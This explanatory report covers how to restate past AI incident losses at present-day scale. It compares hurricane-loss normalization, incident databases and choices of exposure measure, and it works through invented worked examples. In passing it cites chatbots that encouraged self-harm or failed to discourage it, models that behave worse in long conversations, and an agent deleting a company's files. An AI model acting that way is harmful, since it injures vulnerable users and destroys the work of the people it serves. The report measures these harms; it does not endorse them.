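# Normalizing past AI incidents to present deployment scale

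## What does it mean to restate past AI losses at today's scale?

Normalizing a past loss means estimating what the same event would cost under present conditions, so that losses from different years can be compared. Disaster researchers have done this for American hurricanes since the 1990s, because a storm that crossed open beach a century ago would now hit hotels and apartment towers. Losses from failures of artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar problem. Many of the recorded failures date from years when fewer people used AI, when agents (AI programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files for a user) took fewer actions, and when less business depended on either. The original losses may therefore be a poor guide to what similar failures would cost today.

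Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mostly from news stories, rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. It is hard to tell from these counts what caused the rise. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if a count of harms doubles, systems may be failing more often, detection or reporting may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much. These causes can also combine. If use quadrupled while failures per use fell by half, the count would double even though each use had become safer.

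### The parts of a recorded loss

An *incident* is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or actions taken by agents. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the exposure measure that an analyst divides by to get it is the *denominator*. *Severity* is the size of the loss from one harmful event. Together with the share of losses that anyone reports, these quantities multiply out to what a public record shows:

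recorded loss = exposure × harm rate × severity × share reported

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) splits incident counts in much the same way, into the tendency to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use. A record of losses in money also depends on the severity of the harm.

As an invented example, suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, two in every million do harm, and each harmful one costs $5,000. That makes 200 harms and a loss of $1 million. If a tenth of that loss is publicly recorded, the recorded loss is $100,000. Doubling any one of these four numbers raises the recorded loss to $200,000, and a reader who sees only the two recorded totals cannot tell which number changed.

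The share reported here is the share of money lost, not of events. Journalists are more likely to cover large or strange losses than small ones, so a record might include 1% of harmful events but 10% of the money lost. Better reporting also raises recorded losses without changing actual losses.

The missing figure is usually exposure. Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders rarely know how many people use a given system or how many decisions it automates. Analysts must also decide whether to count people, queries or agent actions.

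### The method from hurricane research

The standard hurricane formula has three multipliers:

restated damage = past damage × inflation × wealth per person × population

Each multiplier is the present value divided by the value in the year of the storm. Wealth means real national wealth per person, and population means the number of people living in the coastal counties that the storm struck. For example, a storm might have done $1 billion of damage (the figures are again invented). If prices have since doubled, real wealth per person has risen by half and three times as many people now live in those counties, the restated damage is $1 billion × 2 × 1.5 × 3 = $9 billion.

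Adjusting past losses to present scale can change how they rank. In 2022 terms, *Normalized hurricane damage in the United States* puts the Great Miami hurricane of 1926 at $178 billion and Hurricane Andrew of 1992 at $125 billion, although Andrew was a category 5 storm and the Miami hurricane a category 4. This is probably because the Miami hurricane was larger, with its strongest winds about 20 nautical miles from the centre, compared with 10 in Andrew.

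Hurricane researchers can also check their multipliers against outside evidence. Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues (2018) restated American hurricane losses from 1900 to 2017 and found no trend, which agrees with the separate record of how often hurricanes came ashore and how strong they were. The restated losses would have risen with coastal building if the multipliers had been too small, and fallen if they had been too large. Weinkle and colleagues got a total of about $2 trillion over the 118 years whether they adjusted for population or for the number of housing units.

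Most AI failures have no equivalent check. Meteorologists count landfalls without looking at damage claims, but most AI failures become public only because someone complained, sued or wrote a story. An analyst who chose the wrong multiplier would therefore have little evidence of the mistake.

### The AI version

To get a formula for AI, write out exposure × harm rate × severity for the past year and again for the present one, and divide. The result is:

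present-day loss = past loss × g × change in harm rate × change in severity

The growth factor, g, is present exposure divided by exposure at the time of the past loss. The two changes are also ratios of present to past values, and the change in severity now includes inflation.

Suppose one kind of chatbot failure cost users $2 million in some past year. Since then, use has grown fivefold, failures per conversation have fallen by 60 per cent, and each failure costs one and a half times as much. The restated loss is $2 million × 5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = $6 million. Adjusting only for growth in use, g, would give $10 million, while adjusting only the cost of each event, as the hurricane method does, would give $3 million.

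The hurricane method gives too low a figure for AI because it adjusts only for growth in the damage per event. Coastal growth increases the damage each hurricane does, but not the number that come ashore. More use of AI creates more failures, since every conversation or action is another chance for one. It can also make each failure more severe, if the system that fails now handles more money or serves more people. Growth can therefore enter the AI formula through both g and severity, which makes it easy to count the same growth twice. Whether failures rise in proportion to use is a separate dispute; in this formula, any departure from proportion appears as a change in the harm rate.

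### One event or a whole year's record

Hurricane researchers can restate a century of losses by restating each storm's losses and adding up the results. Doing the same for AI incidents would miss the additional failures that today's greater use would cause. Restating a year's record of AI incidents therefore needs a different formula from restating a single incident.

Restating a single past loss at today's scale means estimating what the same failure would cost if it happened now, which is the past loss × the change in severity. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a purported deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of the YouTube star MrBeast. If scammers made ten times as many of these fakes, her loss would still be about $14,000, because one victim's savings would be roughly the same. But if each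 fake worked as often as before, there would be about ten such victims instead of one, and the year's recorded losses from these scams would total about $140,000.

It does make sense to scale a single event's losses by growth in use when one fault reaches many users at once. In another entry on Atherton's list, the chat platform Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users in July 2026 over harmless images. With twice as many users, the same fault might have banned some 16,000, so the number of users affects the severity of each fault. The number of such faults in a year probably depends on something else, perhaps how often the company changes its software, and multiplying that number by user growth as well would count the growth twice.

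Scaling up a past year's record is also difficult because the mix of systems in it changes from year to year. Booth reports that before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems named most often in incident reports. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the same entries by type, generators of video, voice and images now account for around half of reported incidents. Multiplying the 2021 record by the growth in overall AI use would therefore scale up facial recognition errors by the growth of chatbots. Each kind of system needs its own g, and therefore its own exposure data.

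### The two main public records

Most of the data for these restatements comes from two databases. The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Contributors submit articles and other documents, and human editors group them into incidents, including near misses. The database held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) described its methods, and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted in spring 2026. By 11 November 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1,814. These numbers run slightly ahead of the true count, so the database has grown by a little under a quarter since spring (1,814 ÷ 1,460 = 1.24).

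The other is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, a total of 14,530. By mid-November the total had risen 30 per cent to about 18,935 (18,935 ÷ 14,530 = 1.30), with no breakdown into incidents and hazards. The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for press attention to AI but does not measure how much AI is used.

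The monitor is larger partly because it includes a broader range of events. For 10 November 2026, it lists 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. It can also list one event several times, because its software processes news in four-day windows and can create separate entries for coverage that appears further apart.

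In both databases, the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of harms and can be too high or too low. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor gave 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. The AI Incident Database gave only 12 entries, but these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries that described whole populations of users or chatbots. Paeth and colleagues had anticipated this problem. A popular chatbot can repeat one failure with thousands of people, and editors must decide whether to count that as one incident or thousands. The result of multiplying entries by g therefore depends on how the editors counted.

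The databases also don't include a loss figure for every entry. Recent cases in the AI Incident Database range from a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony to impersonations of executives that allegedly helped defraud companies of about $129 million. The closest to a common severity measure is MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, for which a language model rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because these levels only rank severity, multiplying them by a growth factor doesn't give a usable result.

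The record for a past year also keeps growing long after the year is over. Editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an investment scam that the database dates to January 2020. Several of the new entries concerned Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the database, became curious about the election there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred.

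News-based records also miss most harms. Journalists cover only some events, and only some of their stories reach a database. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting amounts to a fraction of what people experience. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That is more than ten times the total number of entries in the AI Incident Database, though many of these incidents may not meet the database's definition of an incident.

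Multiplying by g does not correct for unrecorded losses. If a record holds a tenth of the losses from 2023, restating it at today's exposure gives about a tenth of what those losses would now come to. Comparing that figure with the recorded losses for 2026 is even riskier, because the share of losses reported may have changed in between, and a change in reporting would then look like a change in risk.

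## Should use be counted in people, queries or agent actions?

If a chatbot's users double and each sends twice as many messages, the growth factor g is 2 when counted in people and 4 when counted in messages. The right unit depends on the harm. Thieves who take over chatbot accounts have more targets when more people sign up, whereas any medical question can get a bad answer. An analyst therefore needs a unit of use where each additional unit adds the same chance of the harm being studied. Miles driven come close for self-driving cars. For most other AI systems, people disagree about which unit to use, and often nobody publishes figures for the best one.

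### Three harm rates for one hospital

Santoro takes healthcare as the hardest case. Hospitals already keep track of adverse events, but no major regulator has set out how to turn those counts into rates of harm from AI. He considers three denominators:

- **Model output:** every prediction, risk score or warning that the system produces, whether or not a clinician looks at it.
- **AI-assisted decision:** every recorded case in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds.
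- **Patient encounter:** every visit or stay during which an AI system is active in any way.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 stays with AI active, and each stay involves five AI-assisted decisions and 200 model outputs. If ten patients are harmed, the harm rate is 1 in 100 stays, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 20,000 outputs.

The three rates can also change independently. If the hospital recalculated every risk score twice as often, the rate per output would halve, although no patient would be any safer. If doctors began asking the system about trivial choices, the rate per decision would fall too. The rate per stay would not change in either case, but it gives equal weight to a stay in which AI did almost nothing and one in which AI determined the diagnosis.

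Decisions look like the best compromise. Santoro thinks hospitals could count them if health records flagged each one, which most record systems do not yet do. Encounters are easier to estimate from existing data. Outputs are the hardest to use, because current systems cannot trace a patient's injury to one output among hundreds.

Santoro adds that each choice of denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output probably draws attention to the model's developer, and a rate per stay to the hospital. Whichever denominator is used, showing that AI caused the harm would take a comparison with unassisted care, since patients also come to harm under doctors who work without AI. Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable overall rate can hide a bad one for a particular group.

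### Cybercrime per user, per website and per gigabyte

Researchers had a similar argument about cybercrime a decade ago. Security firms were publishing raw counts of attacks, most of which were rising. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, divided such counts by measures of the internet's size for 2008 to 2014. New software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can exploit) rose by 18 per cent over the period, but fell by 37 per cent per internet user. The adjusted figures looked better than the raw ones on all 13 measures of attacks, weaknesses and costs.

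But for some of the 13, the direction of the trend depended on the denominator. Zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix, rose per internet user and fell per website. The number of users had grown 1.9-fold (2.93 billion ÷ 1.56 billion) and the number of websites 5.6-fold (969 million ÷ 172 million), so any count that grew by a factor between those two would rise per user and fall per website. Jardine preferred to divide by websites, because they run on software that may contain the flaws. He would rather have used the number of programs running worldwide, but nobody knows that number.

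The size of a fall could vary just as much with the denominator. New vulnerabilities in mobile devices rose from 115 in 2009 to 168 in 2014, but they fell by 68 per cent per mobile broadband subscription and by 98 per cent per gigabyte of mobile data. When he divided web attacks by internet traffic, Jardine warned that streamed video uses a lot of data but adds little risk. Including that video in the denominator makes the internet look safer than it is.

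One of Jardine's adjustments is hard to justify with any denominator. The average cost of a breached record hardly changed, at $202 in 2008 and $201 in 2013. He divided it by the internet's contribution to the economy, to weigh the costs of crime against the benefits of being online, and got a fall of about 15 per cent. But cost per record measures severity, and it is already divided by the number of records. His method would make an identical breach seem cheaper every year that the internet economy grew. An analyst would make the same mistake with AI by dividing the average loss per failure by the number of users.

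The Register's *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015) put "research" in quotation marks and stressed the "relatively poor data" behind the paper. Dan Geer, a security researcher, took the paper more seriously in a column for USENIX (2015). He agreed that counts need a denominator, but objected that nobody can count the opportunities for harm, because connected systems can fail in combinations that no one has thought of.

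Geer's example was Nimda, a virus that spread by five methods at once in September 2001 and left a back door on the machines it infected. An older virus, E911, made computers' modems dial the American emergency number repeatedly. Geer argued that if someone had sent E911 through Nimda's back doors, emergency lines could have gone down across the country. Nobody did, so dividing recorded losses by the number of internet users would not have revealed the danger. He also pointed out that a few enormous events can account for much of the damage, so the overall risk can grow even while ordinary attacks become rarer per user. Jardine's cost data could not settle that point, because they excluded breaches of more than 100,000 records.

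Despite Geer's objection, a rate per user can still show whether a common, well-understood kind of attack is becoming more frequent for the people exposed to it. Jardine (2018), in *Mind the denominator*, still held that counts need adjusting, but conceded that "normalisation cannot make bad measures good". He also discussed dividing by the density of sensors used to detect attacks. For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent might be the number of journalists and researchers looking for failures. Dividing by that number would correct for the share of incidents that get reported, but not for exposure.

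### Putting the denominator in the question

An analyst with ten measures of size to choose from can pick the one that gives the expected answer, even unintentionally. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this with a template called SORT, which requires the analyst to choose a measure before looking at any data. The letters stand for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. They form the question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject and the opportunity define the denominator.

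Their main example is the self-harm question for which they searched the two incident databases. The subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot's failure to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. If the subject were American teenagers who use chatbots, the denominator would be people, and a teenager who had 50 such conversations would add the same exposure as one who had only one.

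The template does not supply the data, and in this example the data did not quite match the question. Mengesha and colleagues first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then took 0.15 per cent of that number, because OpenAI had reported that this share of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Because the 0.15 per cent is fixed, the threefold rise comes entirely from growth in users, and the estimate would miss any increase in the number of these conversations per person. Because the question specifies conversations, readers can see that the estimate counts people instead.

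Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into the template. For fraud with cloned voices, Mengesha and colleagues could estimate how many people might receive such a call, but not how many the fraudsters targeted. They call the number of potential recipients a rather weak denominator. If fraudsters made ten times as many calls to the same population, exposure measured in potential victims would not change.

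### People and messages

AI companies announce user numbers more readily than most other figures. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). According to 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026), ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users about a year after its launch in November 2022, and had 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier.

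People are a sensible unit for harms that happen to each person about once, such as a stolen account or a leaked chat history. But the published counts are hard to compare or combine. OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users, so someone who opens Gemini once in October counts for the whole month but would count in only one week. Adding the two totals would double-count people who use both apps. What a figure covers can also change. The 1 billion active users OpenAI announced in July 2026 also included users of its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work platform, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI повідомила про рекордний рубіж у 1 мільярд активних користувачів* (2026).

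The larger problem is that people now use these systems more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individual users turn to ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, over time. Digi.no's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere* quotes OpenAI as saying that users send about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. The average across all users has probably risen by less, because hundreds of millions of them joined recently.

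The change is quicker among businesses, and a count of users would not show it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's economists of ChatGPT's business customers. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests per active user grew 1.4-fold. Requests to frontier models, the company's most capable, grew 3.5-fold, so their share of all requests grew about 2.5-fold (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

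Messages are a better unit than people for false facts and bad advice, since every answer can be wrong, but the mix of messages has changed since 2024. Work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of consumer ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Writing has dropped from 34 to 21 per cent since July 2024, and practical advice now leads with 28.1 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). If total requests had grown tenfold while work's share fell this much, work requests would have grown only 6.2-fold (10 × 32.2 ÷ 51.6). Scaling a past count of workplace errors, such as invented court cases in legal briefs, by the growth of all messages would then overstate the present-day equivalent by about 60 per cent.

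Some harms also build up over many messages. Mengesha and colleagues note that several people who died by suicide had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages, and that models can behave worse in long conversations. Later messages may therefore be riskier than earlier ones, but a count of messages gives them all equal weight, and a count of conversations gives a thousand-message exchange the same weight as a single question. For this kind of harm, a better unit might be the number of people in very long conversations, which only the companies can count.

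### Tokens and spending

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Providers count tokens for billing, so the totals are exact and recent. Rijo reports that in October 2026 Google was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. That is about 46 trillion a day, up 40 per cent from three months earlier.

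Counting tokens suits failures that can occur anywhere in a long output, such as bugs in generated code, but it exaggerates the growth in exposure to most other harms. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and agents often reread much of their earlier work at each step, all of which adds to the token count. A question that used 500 tokens in 2024 might use 5,000 today (again, invented figures), yet the user still gets one answer, which the extra working may have made more reliable. Reasoning therefore inflates token counts in the same way that video inflates Jardine's gigabytes.

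Token totals also don't show how quickly one model replaces another. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and by 4 December it had processed 100 trillion API tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages about 6 trillion a day, equal to 14 per cent of Google's total daily API traffic in October. A harm rate measured on an older model may not apply to those tokens.

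Spending looks attractive as a denominator because companies keep accounts of it. It may suit losses that depend on how much work a firm gives to AI, since a firm that spends more has probably handed over more. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the growth of enterprise spending on frontier AI at over 300 per cent in 2025, more than a quadrupling.

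Spending is a misleading measure of use, however, because prices change. InternetUA reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, a cheaper model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80 per cent after launch. A customer who kept spending the same amount on Luna could then send five times as many requests, but an analyst who counted dollars would see no growth. If customers move to more expensive models, spending rises faster than use.

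Converting tokens into dollars doesn't help much either. *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) gives Neon's price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, 100 trillion tokens would cost from $300 million to $1.5 billion, depending on the mix of reading and writing, and discounts for repeated text could lower the cost.

### Decisions, agent actions and unsupervised hours

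When an AI system screens job applicants, approves loans or flags benefit claims, the natural unit is the decision, because each one can wrongly turn somebody down. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. More than 90 per cent of employers with such systems rely on them for initial screening. But employers need not disclose when they use AI in screening, vendors do not report volumes and no regulator counts the decisions. The share of companies using the software is a poor substitute because, at 99 per cent, it can hardly rise further, even if the number of applicants the software rejects doubled every year.

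Agent use can be counted in at least two units, tasks and actions, and the choice depends on how the failure happens. If an agent misunderstands its instructions, the mistake happens once per task, however many actions follow. If it can make a mistake at any step, such as deleting the wrong file, each action is a separate chance of harm. For the same number of tasks, an agent that goes from ten actions per task to 200 has the same exposure when counted in tasks and 20 times as much when counted in actions. Actions that a person checks before they take effect should probably count for less, because the check will catch some errors.

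Companies tend to announce how many people use their agents rather than what the agents do. Faisal reports that daily users of Antigravity, Google's coding platform, have risen by more than 60 per cent. User counts are a weak proxy for agent activity, because a programmer who supervises one agent and a programmer who leaves 20 running overnight each count as one daily user. The companies could probably count actions from their own logs, since an agent's commands normally pass through their systems.

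Hours of unsupervised operation matter most when a loss grows until someone notices it. An unwatched agent that starts sending faulty invoices at midnight can send many more by morning than one whose owner is watching. The nearest published figure is from Trout and colleagues, who say the length of task an agent can complete on its own is doubling roughly every four months. Researchers usually express this length as the time the task would take a skilled person, and an agent may need far less. The figure also covers only what agents are able to do, so it doesn't show how often people let them work unsupervised.

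### One loss restated six ways

The table gives the growth factors available from these figures. Each is the later value divided by the earlier one, except where the source gives the growth directly. Mengesha and colleagues collected the user figures for January 2024 and January 2025.

| Measure | From | To | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | November 2023 (100 million) | November 2026 (1.2 billion) | 12 |
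| ChatGPT weekly users | January 2024 (140 million) | November 2026 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT weekly users | August 2024 (200 million) | November 2026 | 6 |
| ChatGPT weekly users | January 2025 (300 million) | November 2026 | 4 |
| ChatGPT weekly users | October 2025 (800 million) | November 2026 | 1.5 |
| Gemini app monthly users | October 2025 (about 650 million) | October 2026 (1 billion) | 1.5 |
| Enterprise spending on frontier AI | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | More than 4 |
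| Requests per ChatGPT business user | April 2026 | November 2026 | 1.4 |
| Frontier-model requests per ChatGPT business user | April 2026 | November 2026 | 3.5 |
| Google API tokens per minute | July 2026 (about 23 billion) | October 2026 (32 billion) | 1.4 |

Only the user counts go back to 2023. Restating a 2024 loss by any other measure requires extrapolating a shorter series backwards or forwards. Suppose one kind of AI failure cost people $1 million in December 2024, and neither the harm rate nor the severity has changed since. The next table restates that month's losses at late 2026 exposure.

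| Unit of exposure | Calculation | Restated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 | $4 million |
| All requests | 4 × 1.4 | $5.6 million |
| Requests to frontier models | 4 × 3.5 | $14 million |
| Tokens, if they grew 40 per cent a quarter for two years | 1.4⁸ = 14.8 | $14.8 million |
| Spending, if 2026 repeated the growth of 2025 | 4 × 4 | $16 million |
| Length of task an agent can complete, doubling every four months | 2⁶ = 64 | $64 million |

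The highest answer is 16 times the lowest. Only the $4 million figure is based on measurements that cover nearly the whole period. The two figures for requests combine growth in ChatGPT's mostly consumer audience with growth in requests per business user, and they leave out any rise in requests per user before April 2026. The figures for tokens and spending are based on growth measured over a few months or a year. Extending that growth rate to two years is a strong assumption in such a fast-changing market. The $64 million figure is the least credible because it is based on growth in ability rather than use. Without it, the highest answer is still four times the lowest.

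Averaging the six answers would not help, because most of them measure the wrong thing for any given harm. If the $1 million came from stolen accounts, $4 million is the best of the six. If it came from bad advice, the figure for all requests is closer, though probably too low. Combining several measures of use into one index, as Trout and colleagues do for frontier AI, makes the result depend less on any single measure but does not show which one the harm rises and falls with.

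The date of the loss can matter as much as the unit. Incident records sometimes give only a year, and the growth factor for ChatGPT's users is 8.6 from January 2024 but 4 from the end of December 2024. Scaled by user growth alone, a $1 million loss dated "2024" could therefore become anything from $4 million to $8.6 million.

Losses caused by agents are the hardest to adjust to present scale. Far fewer people ran agents in 2024 than used chatbots, and each agent could do less on its own than agents can now, so agent actions have probably grown much faster than ChatGPT's audience. A factor of 4 is therefore likely too low for a December 2024 incident in which an agent deleted a company's files. None of the other figures in the table counts agent actions, so they can't be used to estimate how much higher the factor should be.

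## How much more would the same failure cost now that more depends on AI?

A count of requests gives the same weight to a request for a joke and an instruction to pay a supplier, even though a bad joke does no harm and a payment to the wrong account may lose a firm the whole sum. Restating a past loss at present scale therefore requires an estimate of how much the severity of failures has changed, as well as how much use has grown.

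The severity of a failure depends on what the system can do, how much money or data it controls and how soon someone can stop it. It also depends on whether users have a substitute and how many organisations share the same provider. Researchers have published figures that relate to most of these factors, though very few are in dollars.

### What agents can change, and how fast people can stop them

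*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use. Even if total tool use had stayed the same, agents would have used action tools 2.4 times as often (65 ÷ 27). However, Stein measured use by downloads, and some downloaded tools may go unused.

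Stein also rated each tool's stakes, using a US government scale that ranks occupations by how much their decisions matter. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Tools for trading or for managing access to company documents rank higher, and those for financial transactions are growing fast. Because the scale only provides a ranking, it can't be used to estimate how much losses would grow as the share of high-stakes tools grows.

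The value of what an agent controls is a more direct measure of the loss. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live customer system and catastrophic in a regulated financial one. Their method for pricing insurance scores each action on five traits, including how many things it can affect and how irreversible it is. It multiplies the other four traits by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method then converts the score into dollars using the value of the customer's assets.

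In a simulated set of agent tasks, prices that ignored the customer and the task missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700. Accounting for the customer, the task and the agent's actions cut the error to $569. An analyst who gives every user of a product the same severity could therefore be badly wrong. The simulation's own rules generated these losses, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with real claims.

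How soon someone can stop an agent is easier to observe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of its Claude models. Claude classified 73 per cent of the calls as having a person involved in some way and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, as irreversible. People were involved less often in the hardest tasks (67 per cent of calls) than in the simplest (87 per cent).

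Supervision also changes as people get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have switched from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. That works for mistakes people can reverse, but it comes too late for those they can't, such as deleting a file with no backup.

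Half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent sending one faulty invoice a minute would send about 45 in an unwatched run of that length, up from about 25. These figures are almost a year old, and the use of agents has grown quickly since.

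### When the provider goes down

A failure costs less if people can switch to another system or do the work themselves. Wu (2026) tested this in *AIDA* with a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. The registry includes 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at suppliers of foundation models, the large general models that other firms build products on. Wu compared these disruptions with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make.

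On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to about two-thirds of normal. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as before. These traders evidently rely on AI to write their software but not to run it, since a program that competes to trade within seconds cannot wait for a language model to reply. The outages delayed their work, but Wu does not estimate what the delay cost.

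A firm whose agents answer customers or approve payments would lose the service itself. This kind of use appears to be growing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers AI spending by firms that use Ramp, a corporate payments company. Customer service and support teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2026 to 13.3 per cent in October. But heavy use doesn't always mean dependence. Wu cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues' (2025) finding that support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

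Many firms already pay for a second AI provider that could serve as a substitute if the first fails. In October, 44.8 per cent of Ramp's client firms paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 56.8 per cent paid for any AI at all. So at least 28.6 per cent paid both companies (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), about half of those that paid for AI. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* describes a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies in which about 85 per cent used OpenAI and 55 per cent used Anthropic, so at least 40 per cent used both.

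A firm that pays two AI providers may still be unable to switch between them quickly. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 52 of the 75 firms with OpenAI's agent-building tools had made them their main platform. Those firms might have to rebuild their agents before moving to another provider. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring what a firm would lose by switching as the gap in test scores between its model and the best substitute from another provider. It also warns that any substitute would first need its own security and legal review.

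### Why adoption figures understate dependence

The most widely quoted measure of how much business depends on AI is the share of firms that use it at all, which the US Census Bureau surveys every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* follows the national figure, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the results by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results with surveys of workers and executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

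| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI (Census) | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US firms that use AI (Census) | Late September to early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more staff that use AI (Census, average of six surveys) | To early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US firms that use AI, weighted by employment (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
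| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp's client firms that pay for AI | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |

The figures differ mainly because they count different things. Allen notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but provide 56 per cent of the jobs. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI, so counting every firm equally, regardless of size, produces the lowest figure.

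The official series also has breaks, because the Bureau has changed its survey question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and after that it asked about use in any business function. Among the largest firms, the share answering yes rose from around 12 per cent in September 2025 to around 30 per cent by February 2026, probably more because of the new question than because of increased use. Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order. A growth factor calculated across either change would reflect the new wording as well as any change in use.

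Even a consistent series would miss most of the growth in dependence, because it counts each firm only once. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that runs its customer service on AI agents. Among Ramp's clients, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm in the top 1 per cent spends about $10,200, or 625 times as much.

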